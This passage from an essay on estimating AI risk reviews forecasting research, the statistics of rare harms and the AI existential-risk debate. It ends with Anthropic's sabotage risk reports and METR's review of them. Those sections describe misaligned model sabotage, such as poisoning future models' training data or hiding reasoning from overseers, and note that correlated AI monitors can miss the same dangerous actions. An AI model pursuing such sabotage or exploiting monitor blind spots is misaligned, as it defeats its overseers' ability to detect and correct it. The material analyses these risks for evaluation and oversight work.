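Of these forecasts, 94% were on the correct side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074, whereas always giving the events' overall frequency as the probability would have scored 0.240. Discrimination was very good. Given a random event that happened and a random one that didn't, there was about a 94% chance that the analysts had assigned a higher probability to the one that happened. Counting the vague outcomes as partly right, or treating forecasts without numbers as 50%, would have raised the Brier score only to 0.090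 or 0.097.

The analysts' main error was *underconfidence*, meaning their probabilities were too close to 50%. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes think the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and readers. That is plausible, but the study didn't vary how accountable the analysts were. The analysts also chose what to forecast, so their scores can't be compared directly with those of people who answer someone else's questions.

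Written numbers made all of these measurements possible. They also allowed the researchers to compare senior analysts with junior ones (the seniors discriminated better) and to correct the underconfidence. For the correction, they changed each forecast $f$ to

$$t = \frac{f^{2.2}}{f^{2.2} + (1-f)^{2.2}}$$

which turns 75% into about 92%. In a simpler version that used only the analysts' nine values, 25% became 10%, 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%. This cut the average gap between forecasts and frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

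The same correction would dangerously understate the risk at the hospital. The simple version turns every 10% into zero, and the formula would reduce the estimated risk of 0.23% to less than two in a million. The Canadian scale had no value between 0 and 10%, so the record doesn't show how well the analysts could judge small risks. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to adopt the correction without first studying their own forecasts.

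Forecasts expressed in words can also build such a record if the words have agreed meanings. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes translated terms like "likely" into numbers and again found very good calibration and discrimination, though the forecasts were underconfident. They could code only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts. In the earlier study, they had found "could" and "might" too imprecise to translate.

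### Testing a structured argument

Intelligence agencies have also tried to improve accuracy by structuring analysts' reasoning. Their best-known method is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer designed to counter *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). Only the negative ratings count, so the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

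This rule is the reverse of the Pathfinder method that ignored evidence against a disease, and it can also mislead. Suppose five pieces of evidence score 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 on hypothesis A, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 on hypothesis B. ACH ranks B above A because the evidence against B is weaker, even though almost nothing supports B.

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half of them, chosen at random, took the usual half-day of ACH training and then had to use the method. The others worked however they liked. Everyone had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common each of twelve characteristics was in each tribe. By Bayes' theorem, assuming the characteristics were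 independent, the man had a 46% chance of belonging to the third tribe and a 31% chance of belonging to the fourth.

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Used the size of each tribe | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how informative each clue was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Scored the clues consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Drew a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
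| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Some of the totals are smaller because not every analyst in the comparison group left enough written work to check. Neither group did much better than guessing, which would be right one time in four. ACH has no step for base rates, which may explain why so few of its users considered the size of each tribe.

The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. Each analyst's probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.14). Random numbers would have been off by 33 points. ACH made analysts much better at rating how useful each clue was, but it didn't make their probabilities more accurate. In a safety review, a table of evidence could similarly look good without making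 the verdict more accurate.

Defenders of ACH can object that real intelligence problems don't come with exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method which fails on a simple problem is unlikely to succeed on a messier one. That is only partly convincing, because ACH is partly meant to make analysts consider hypotheses they would otherwise overlook, and the task listed all four hypotheses for them. Most of the trained analysts also departed from the method, and only five of the 25 relied solely on the evidence against each hypothesis. The experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after a short course, which is probably how a busy safety team would use it.

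### Correcting and averaging the answers

A simple correction to the same analysts' probabilities helped more than the structured method did. If someone assigns probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% to four mutually exclusive possibilities, the total is 120%, and subtracting 5 points from each brings it to 100%. Corrections like this reduced the analysts' average error from 23 to 15 percentage points. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9 points, and averaging as few as three people's answers gave most of that improvement.

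Some of this gain was automatic. The same correction reduced the error of random numbers from 33 to 21 points, because the random numbers were too high on average. But averaging also steadily improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it didn't do for random numbers, so the analysts did have some knowledge.

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' theorem. Neither method made people more accurate or better at handling correlated evidence, and ACH made their probabilities less coherent. Once again, correcting and averaging the probabilities produced large gains. Both steps require numbers, so analysts who use words such as "plausible" and "equivocal" would first have to assign them numerical values.

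Averaging estimates does not remove a mistake that all the hospital's reviewers share, such as wrongly assuming that the live data resemble the test data. The evidence from inside intelligence agencies is also less clear. Researchers reported that a classified American prediction market, which pools analysts' forecasts, was more accurate than conventional analysis. Mandel (2019), who has recommended that agencies try such pooling, advises some scepticism about whether the market was more accurate and whether pooling was the reason.

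### Building a model as a group

CREATE, a later IARPA programme, paid four university teams to develop software for structured group reasoning. One team, led from Monash University in Australia, produced BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi). Its users draw a Bayesian network of the possible causes and evidence, which makes their reasons visible, as an argument does. They then enter probabilities, and the computer combines them, so the users don't have to weigh the evidence by judgement. At each step they work alone before they see and discuss their colleagues' versions, and they finish by writing a report.

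IARPA arranged an independent trial of all four systems, but so many unpaid volunteers left that it ended early without useful data. The BARD team ran its own experiment with 256 paid participants, described in *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020). It randomly assigned 198 of them to 25 BARD teams and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. Over five weeks they solved three problems. In one, a piece of evidence had two possible causes, and confirming one cause should make the other less likely again. In another, two sources tended to make the same mistakes, so the second added less than it seemed to.

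Markers gave points for correct probabilities and for stating particular reasons. The average BARD team beat the average individual by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations, depending on the problem. By comparison, CREATE's most ambitious target was 1.0. A university term of argument mapping, in which students diagram the structure of arguments, had improved critical-thinking scores by about 0.6 at best.

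Part of BARD's advantage could have come from putting six to nine people on a team, since no groups worked without BARD. An earlier experiment suggests that teamwork wasn't the whole explanation, because individuals using BARD beat individuals using a word processor by 0.8 standard deviations overall and by 1.4 on the explicit questions. The BARD researchers also wrote or chose problems that suited Bayesian networks, and about half of the participants dropped out before the end.

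A larger limitation for safety work is that the problems supplied every probability needed, so participants only had to combine the figures correctly. BARD could stop a hospital reviewer from counting four batches of similar tests as four independent reasons, but the reviewer would still need another way to estimate how likely the agent is to make a serious error on live data.

### Reasons that go with accuracy

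Some habits of reasoning are more common among accurate forecasters. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues used software to analyse the reasons people wrote beside their tournament forecasts (*What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, 2022). The best forecasters more often weighed conflicting considerations and made more comparisons with similar past events. In the experiment with the four tribes, four of the five analysts who were consistent in scoring the clues chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the 29 who weren't.

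These correlations may arise because careful or well-informed people both write better reasons and make better forecasts. If so, telling others to write "on the other hand" would improve their prose but not their forecasts. Once a manager grades reports on such features, writers also have an incentive to add them for show, and language models can add them easily.

Randomly assigning forecasters to training gives better evidence about causes. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that, over four years of tournaments, a course of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with no training. The course covered base rates, common biases and how to extrapolate trends. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, also found that training and teamwork improved accuracy. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues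 found that training and teamwork made people's written reasons more like those of the best forecasters. This is consistent with better reasoning having improved the forecasts, though the training may have changed the reasons and the forecasts separately.

Training and teamwork also helped people make finer distinctions in probability. Friedman and colleagues estimated how many categories each person could use before extra precision stopped helping. The average superforecaster could use about eleven. Training added roughly 0.6 of a category and working in a team about 0.5, while education and numeracy made no clear difference. These results are encouraging for organisations whose staff are uneasy with numbers. But every group in these tournaments gave probabilities, so none of the training studies compared a numerical judgment with an argument that ended in a grade.

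*Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) found that briefly teaching 43 analysts how to represent and combine information made their probabilities more coherent. The study compared the same analysts before and after the lesson, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Even so, the result suggests that ACH's failure is not a reason to avoid teaching analysts to structure evidence. ACH required analysts to ignore the evidence in favour of a hypothesis and did not include base rates, but a better method could avoid both faults.

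### What a safety team can borrow

Questions about catastrophic harm from AI differ from most of these questions in how often the event happens and how soon the answer is known. The published figures for the Canadian record fit either about 40% or about 60% of the predicted events having happened, and the forecasts extended about a year ahead at most. When risks are as small as the hospital's threshold of 0.2%, good and bad judges get nearly the same Brier scores, so a tournament could hardly be used to find the best reviewers the way one was used to find superforecasters.

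A safety team can still use these methods on the common events that lead up to harm. Before a rehearsal, each of the hospital's reviewers could write down the probability that the agent has a near miss, that a person notices it in time, and that staff restore the database within two hours. Each question would have a clear answer by the next morning. After a few dozen rehearsals, the hospital would know whose probabilities were too extreme and whether averaging three reviewers was more accurate than using one. Those results would improve the estimates for each stage, but they wouldn't prove that the reviewers can judge a harm that has never occurred.

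The team also cannot safely assume that its errors will resemble those of the Canadian analysts. They had no say in the policies their forecasts informed, and they answered to readers who would remember a confident mistake. A developer who assesses its own model may gain from a release and face colleagues who hope for one. That pressure could easily produce probabilities of harm that are too low, and the Canadian correction would lower them further.

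## Rare and unprecedented harms

The hospital can count near misses, but serious harm is usually much rarer, and some harms that people fear from AI have never happened. In these cases a decision may depend on a probability so small that nobody can measure it.

### What a clean record proves

If the probability of harm is $p$ per run and the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ runs all end harmlessly is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually take the largest $p$ that would still give such a clean record a 5% chance as the upper limit:

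$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications, or who haven't yet had a disaster themselves. They advise using it only when there are more than 30 patients.

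The hospital's 400 harmless runs give an upper limit of 0.75%, well above the 0.2% threshold. The agent would need about 1,500 harmless runs to bring the limit down to 0.2%. Many acceptable agents would fail this test. An agent with a true risk of 0.1%, half the threshold, would have only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 runs without harm.

The 0.75% is an upper limit, and treating it as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the 5% suggests. If each of three independent stages has a 5% chance of exceeding its limit, the chance that all three do is one in 8,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative", which means starting with what is already known about the risk and updating it with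 the test results.

Starting from a supposedly neutral assumption doesn't avoid this work, because different neutral assumptions can lead to different decisions from the same test results. If every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, 400 clean runs give an average risk of 1/402, or 0.25%, and the hospital should refuse. Another standard neutral assumption, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives 0.5/401, or 0.12%, and the hospital should go ahead.

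### When clean tests say little

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers from a model. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. This limit is useful for common harms but nearly useless for rare ones. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%. The chance of a clean result is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, so a clean result reduces the probability the reviewer gives the higher rate only from 50% to 44%.

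The limit also assumes independent trials. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well. With groups of ten similar prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the usual correction divides the number of trials by 1.9. If the hospital's runs overlapped to this extent, 400 of them would count as about 210 independent runs, and the limit would be roughly 1.4%. Even 40,000 clean runs would not remove the doubt about the live data, because a test places no limit on the risk in real use without an argument that connects the two, as Kaur notes.

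Making tests more informative can help more than running more of them. Kaur imagines an expert attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. About 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary prompts would provide equally strong evidence about the two rates above. But the tester has to know that the attack works on unsafe models, which requires trying it on one. The hospital could do something similar by planting tricky appointments in the test database and checking that a deliberately faulty agent deletes them.

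A clean record on single attempts may also be weak evidence about repeated ones. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with four steps, such as an AI agent setting up its own computing infrastructure. Testers start the agent at each step ten times, and it fails all 40 times. Suppose the testers want 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the task in real use is below 1%. They could allow at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress after a failure. These figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the tests, which the tests can't establish.

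Testers can also estimate the chance of meeting a new kind of failure. The Good–Turing method divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of trials. The hospital has seen one near miss in 400 runs, so the chance that the next run produces a new kind of failure is about 0.25%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit on this chance that stays valid whenever the testers stop. On records of coding agents, this limit was tighter than those based on Good–Turing, but it applies only to conditions like those already tested.

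### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Life-critical software would require an impractical amount of testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider an aircraft system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would fail about once in ten billion hours. Engineers testing a single copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

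One possible shortcut is to measure how quickly a program improves as programmers fix its bugs, then extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

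Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million executions and runs once a second. If the failures are independent, the chance that two versions fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. If they aren't, it could be as high as 1%. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, and found many more shared failures than independence would predict. For very reliable systems, more testing can't confirm the assumption. If shared failures happened once every ten million hours, engineers who tested for a century would probably see none.

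AI developers face the same problem when they use several models to monitor another. If each of three monitors misses 1% of dangerous actions, all three would miss one in a million if their mistakes were independent. But models trained on similar data are likely to miss some of the same actions, so the combined miss rate would probably be higher.

Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a less demanding requirement or give up on proving by experiment that a system meets the original one. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also calls the levels of reliability that science can justify "relatively modest". Systems that act rarely and are quick to test are an exception. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing could show that it meets Butler and Finelli's one-in-a-billion requirement.

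That exception doesn't help with catastrophes. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets a yearly limit of one in ten million. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that a system meets this limit would take about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe. Anyone who claims so low a probability must rely on an argument about how the system works, and the argument may be wrong.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

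Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk if the calculation is sound. The overall probability of harm has two parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})$$

This is one way to specify the function that Barrett and colleagues left open for combining the probability in a claim with confidence in the claim. It also requires the probability of harm if the argument is wrong.

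Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, and one in a thousand arguments of this quality contains a serious flaw. The overall chance of disaster then depends heavily on the rate of serious flaws.

| Probability of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 in a million |
| 1% | 11 in a million |
| 10% | 101 in a million |

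In the second row, the possibility of a flaw accounts for 10 of the 11 chances in a million. If the developer refined the calculation and reduced the claimed risk from one in a million to one in a billion, the overall figure would fall only to 10 in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw instead would reduce it to 6. The strength of the argument therefore limits how low a probability anyone can credibly claim. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist at an Oxford conference spoke of a risk below $10^{-40}$. No human argument is reliable enough to support that figure as an overall probability.

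The evidence suggests that one flaw in a thousand is not too high a guess. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get doses wrong in about 1–2% of cases, although they know that lives depend on the arithmetic. The theory behind a calculation can also be wrong, and so can the model that applies it. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

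The safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York is a closer example. Physicists had worried that the collider might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into the same material. A study put the chance below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. A 0.01% chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw in the argument. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the study had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though people can only observe a planet that has survived.

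When they closed the gap, however, the upper limit on the risk fell to one in a trillion. A flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion, and most flaws probably don't mean that disaster is likely. The probability of harm given a flaw is therefore the weakest part of the method. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give it, so people can set it high to stop a project or very low to support one.

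A risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so extra uncertainty is much more likely to raise it. The objection that uncertainty could just as well lower a risk holds for risks near 50%. Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems equally likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the method to their own paper. If they corrected a reported risk from one in a billion to one in a million, and there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the reported figure should stand, the average would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

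The best way to lower the overall risk is to find a second, independent argument. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano did this for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, that even stable ones would probably keep an electric charge that made them easy to rule out, and that even stable, neutral ones would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of a flaw and share no assumptions, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Few AI safety arguments have a second, independent argument behind them.

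The formula is useful for ordinary risks too. If the hospital's rehearsal goes well, the weighted estimate of harm falls to about 0.03%. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this estimate is unsound, perhaps because staff rehearsed with an old copy of the database. The run then stays below the 0.2% threshold only if the probability of harm, if the estimate is unsound, is under about 3.4%. A reviewer can ask staff about that probability directly, which is easier than arguing about whether 0.03% should be 0.02%.

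### The dispute over catastrophe

People disagree about whether to give any probability for the most extreme harm, human extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, say there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to point to how often similar events have happened, but there have been none. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgment, which forecasters normally defend with their track record.

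They argue that a track record can't be used to identify a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. They illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. To be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead, one would need about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or about a hundred million with a logarithmic score.

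Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers, but they object to governments using them to restrict people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models. They argue that a government owes the people it restricts an explanation, and that citing an expert estimate of 10% doesn't provide one. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers.

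In the largest attempt to settle such disagreements, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The "concerned" group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the "skeptical" group gave 0.12%.

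The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. Forecasters had greatly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and domain experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

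The results don't show that the worried experts were also right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. People with better short-term scores were no more or less worried about long-term risks, and fast progress doesn't by itself make a catastrophe likely. The results do weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who used these estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters'. Three months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had themselves warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to questions about existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins are hard to find.

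The argument resumed in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. According to *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026), Hubinger spoke after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill called it irresponsible for technologists to spread such fear. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected specifically to the number. Most people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job will assume that it comes from data or a tested model, but it is a personal judgment. Gold agrees that AI is dangerous and wants researchers to warn people by explaining how things could go wrong, without giving a figure.

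Defenders of numbers reply that refusing to state a probability doesn't remove it from the decision. A hospital that allows the clean-up acts as if the risk were below 0.2%, whether or not anyone says so. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development and favour policies that would be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". A reader commenting on their essay asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. Numbers also let others see how much someone has changed their mind after new evidence.

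This reply is right, but it proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest. A decision implies only that the risk is above or below some threshold, not that it is 12% rather than 15%, and it doesn't make an unsupported number any better supported. Gold's objection is strongest against a bare figure in a headline, and much weaker against a figure given with reasons, a range and a plain statement that it is one person's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is a reasonable political principle, but it is a view about which mistake would be worse, not evidence that the risk is low.

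### Ranges and ignorance

If a decision depends only on whether a probability is above or below a threshold, a range may be enough. A range can still treat some values as likelier than others. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, since "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several powers of ten. This is good advice for describing what is known, but a single decision still depends on the average.

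With *imprecise probabilities*, the reviewer goes further and keeps every value that the evidence allows, without saying which are likelier. At the hospital, these might run from 0.075% to 0.6%. On average, the clean-up gains 0.63 units at the lower end and loses 2 units at the upper end. Under a cautious rule, the hospital would allow the run only if every value in the range favoured it, so it would refuse. Under another rule, the reviewer would report that the evidence doesn't settle the matter and ask for a rehearsal.

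Using either rule is more honest than making up an average, but someone still has to justify the ends of the range. For unprecedented harms, the range can easily become so wide that the cautious rule forbids everything and the patient rule never leads to a decision. A range of 0.12% to 20% for an AI catastrophe would help only someone whose threshold lay outside it.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests that some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank.

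| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a star? | 1/3 | One of the three sides you have seen has a star |
| How strongly does the evidence support a star? | 1/6 | You know of only one star among six sides |
| How far is a star still possible? | 4/6 | Only two sides are certainly blank |

The second and third answers are the belief and plausibility of belief functions, which engineers also use in safety arguments. Lohn writes them as three shares, which for the die are 1/6 evidence for, 2/6 evidence against and 3/6 ignorance. The likelihood is the first share divided by the sum of the first two, or 1/3, which assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. If each hidden side were equally likely to be a star or a blank, the chance of a star would be 5/12. With no evidence either way, Lohn's formula is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

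An expert who says 25% may have good evidence on both sides (0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance) or almost no evidence (0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance). Two groups whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 could agree about how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much is unknown.

The missing information also matters when someone combines opinions. If two independent experts say 15% and 20%, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 32% when both mean that they have some evidence for a catastrophe and know nothing else. It gives 4.2% when both mean that the rest of their evidence is firmly against a catastrophe. An official who has only the two numbers can't tell which result applies.

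Lohn therefore wants officials to ask, whenever they ask for a probability, how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions are about argument strength, but their answers would also be numbers. Lohn concedes that these numbers are still "attempts to quantify the unknowable" and may be less accurate than probabilities, which experts have more practice giving. The questions would probably be useful even if experts answered in words.

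### The engineers who would drop the numbers

Some engineers would leave out predicted frequencies altogether. British law requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Miller (2019), in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, argues that companies can show this only with a "Well-Reasoned Argument", in which they identify the foreseeable hazards, examine what each could lead to, and show that they have taken every reasonable measure to control them. Miller says the law doesn't require anyone to quantify a risk, and that the only regulations that once did, those for offshore installations, no longer do.

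Miller lists eight errors in computer models of industrial accidents. For example, most of the data on leaks come from small ones, which have different causes from the large leaks that lead to disasters. Records may show how many plants exploded during startup, but not how often startups end in an explosion, because nobody counts the successful ones. Even very large errors can go unnoticed for years. Miller reports that this happened in two murder trials, where expert witnesses gave probabilities that were wrong by factors of a billion or more.

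In Miller's studies of explosions, models that predicted frequencies could do little more than rank pieces of equipment. Detailed physical simulations of a few chosen explosions cost about the same and led to better ways of limiting the damage. This is one engineer's experience, not a controlled comparison, and Miller doesn't show that plants with well-reasoned arguments have fewer accidents.

The legal argument also has a weak point, because a company can't apply the "reasonably practicable" test without some idea of how large the risk is. In the 1949 judgment that defined the term, Lord Asquith weighed the amount of risk against the cost of avoiding it. Miller's approach works best when a precaution is so cheap that a very rough idea of the risk is enough. If having the hospital's agent mark appointments instead of deleting them costs 0.01 units, it is worth doing as long as it lowers the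 risk by more than 0.002 percentage points. Nearly any plausible account of the danger would justify expecting a reduction that large. But after staff have taken all the cheap precautions, somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough to start the run.

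## What AI developers and their reviewers write

AI developers have started to publish their own answers to that question. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has issued several reports on how dangerous its models are. The reports contain many measurements, but Anthropic rates the risk itself in words.

### The 2025 pilot

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 to be "very low, but not completely negligible". They used "sabotage" to mean misaligned actions that the model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Their wording sets an upper and a lower limit on the risk, but readers have to guess where those limits are.

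Bowman and colleagues chose the title "risk report" because "safety case" might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level fixed beforehand, when they were only describing the level they saw. The distinction didn't last even within Anthropic, since a later account of the exercise is titled *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The distinction matters because a risk rating without a fixed limit isn't enough to decide whether to deploy a model. The pilot didn't require that decision, because Opus 4 was already in use.

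The pilot rests on three general claims about Opus 4. The model is unreliable at very complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning when it attempts them, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. Bowman and colleagues didn't think these claims were enough, so they also examined nine pathways to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models, and estimated the strength of the obstacles to each.

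### Grading the argument apart from the conclusion

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to unpublished evidence for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR grades each of the report's claims on three points: whether the reasoning supports the claim (analytical rigor), whether Anthropic explained the evidence clearly and left no gaps it could easily have filled (adequacy of information), and whether METR agrees with the claim.

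| Claim | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 adds very little catastrophic risk | Non-critical issue | Non-critical issue | Agree |
| It is unreliable at very complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |

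"Sufficient" means that METR found at most minor issues. A "non-critical" issue is significant but does not overturn the report's main conclusion, and a "critical" one would make METR disagree with that conclusion. METR graded no claim "critical" and agreed with Anthropic about all nine pathways.

These grades measure argument strength, and they are more useful than a single verdict because they show where the argument is weak. METR's main doubt was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals "instinctually", without writing out reasoning that a person could read, and this slightly lowered its confidence in the conclusion. METR also asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, so that readers would know which result would change the conclusion if it turned out differently. An attack graph also shows which result would do this.

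An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the issues in the draft. The review therefore improved the argument, but the drop in issues doesn't mean that the model became safer.

METR was less careful with its words for risk. In its review, it called the risk "very low" in some places and "low" in others, including in two statements of the pilot's main conclusion. Less than a year later, Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" made the news, though the inconsistency probably seemed harmless when METR wrote the review.

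### A formula filled with words

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers the dangers of misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The part on misalignment is the most formal and deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic uses internally.

Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned computations, given whatever prevents or limits that harm. Roughly, a computation other than an honest mistake is misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

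The report divides this total into three parts. One is harm from misalignment that arises naturally and acts through any of eight listed pathways, much the same as those in the pilot. Another is natural misalignment that acts in some way not on the list, and the last is misalignment that someone engineered on purpose. Anthropic then splits the listed part by kind of misalignment and writes each kind as a product. In symbols,

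$$R = \sum_i P_i \times H_i \times U_i$$

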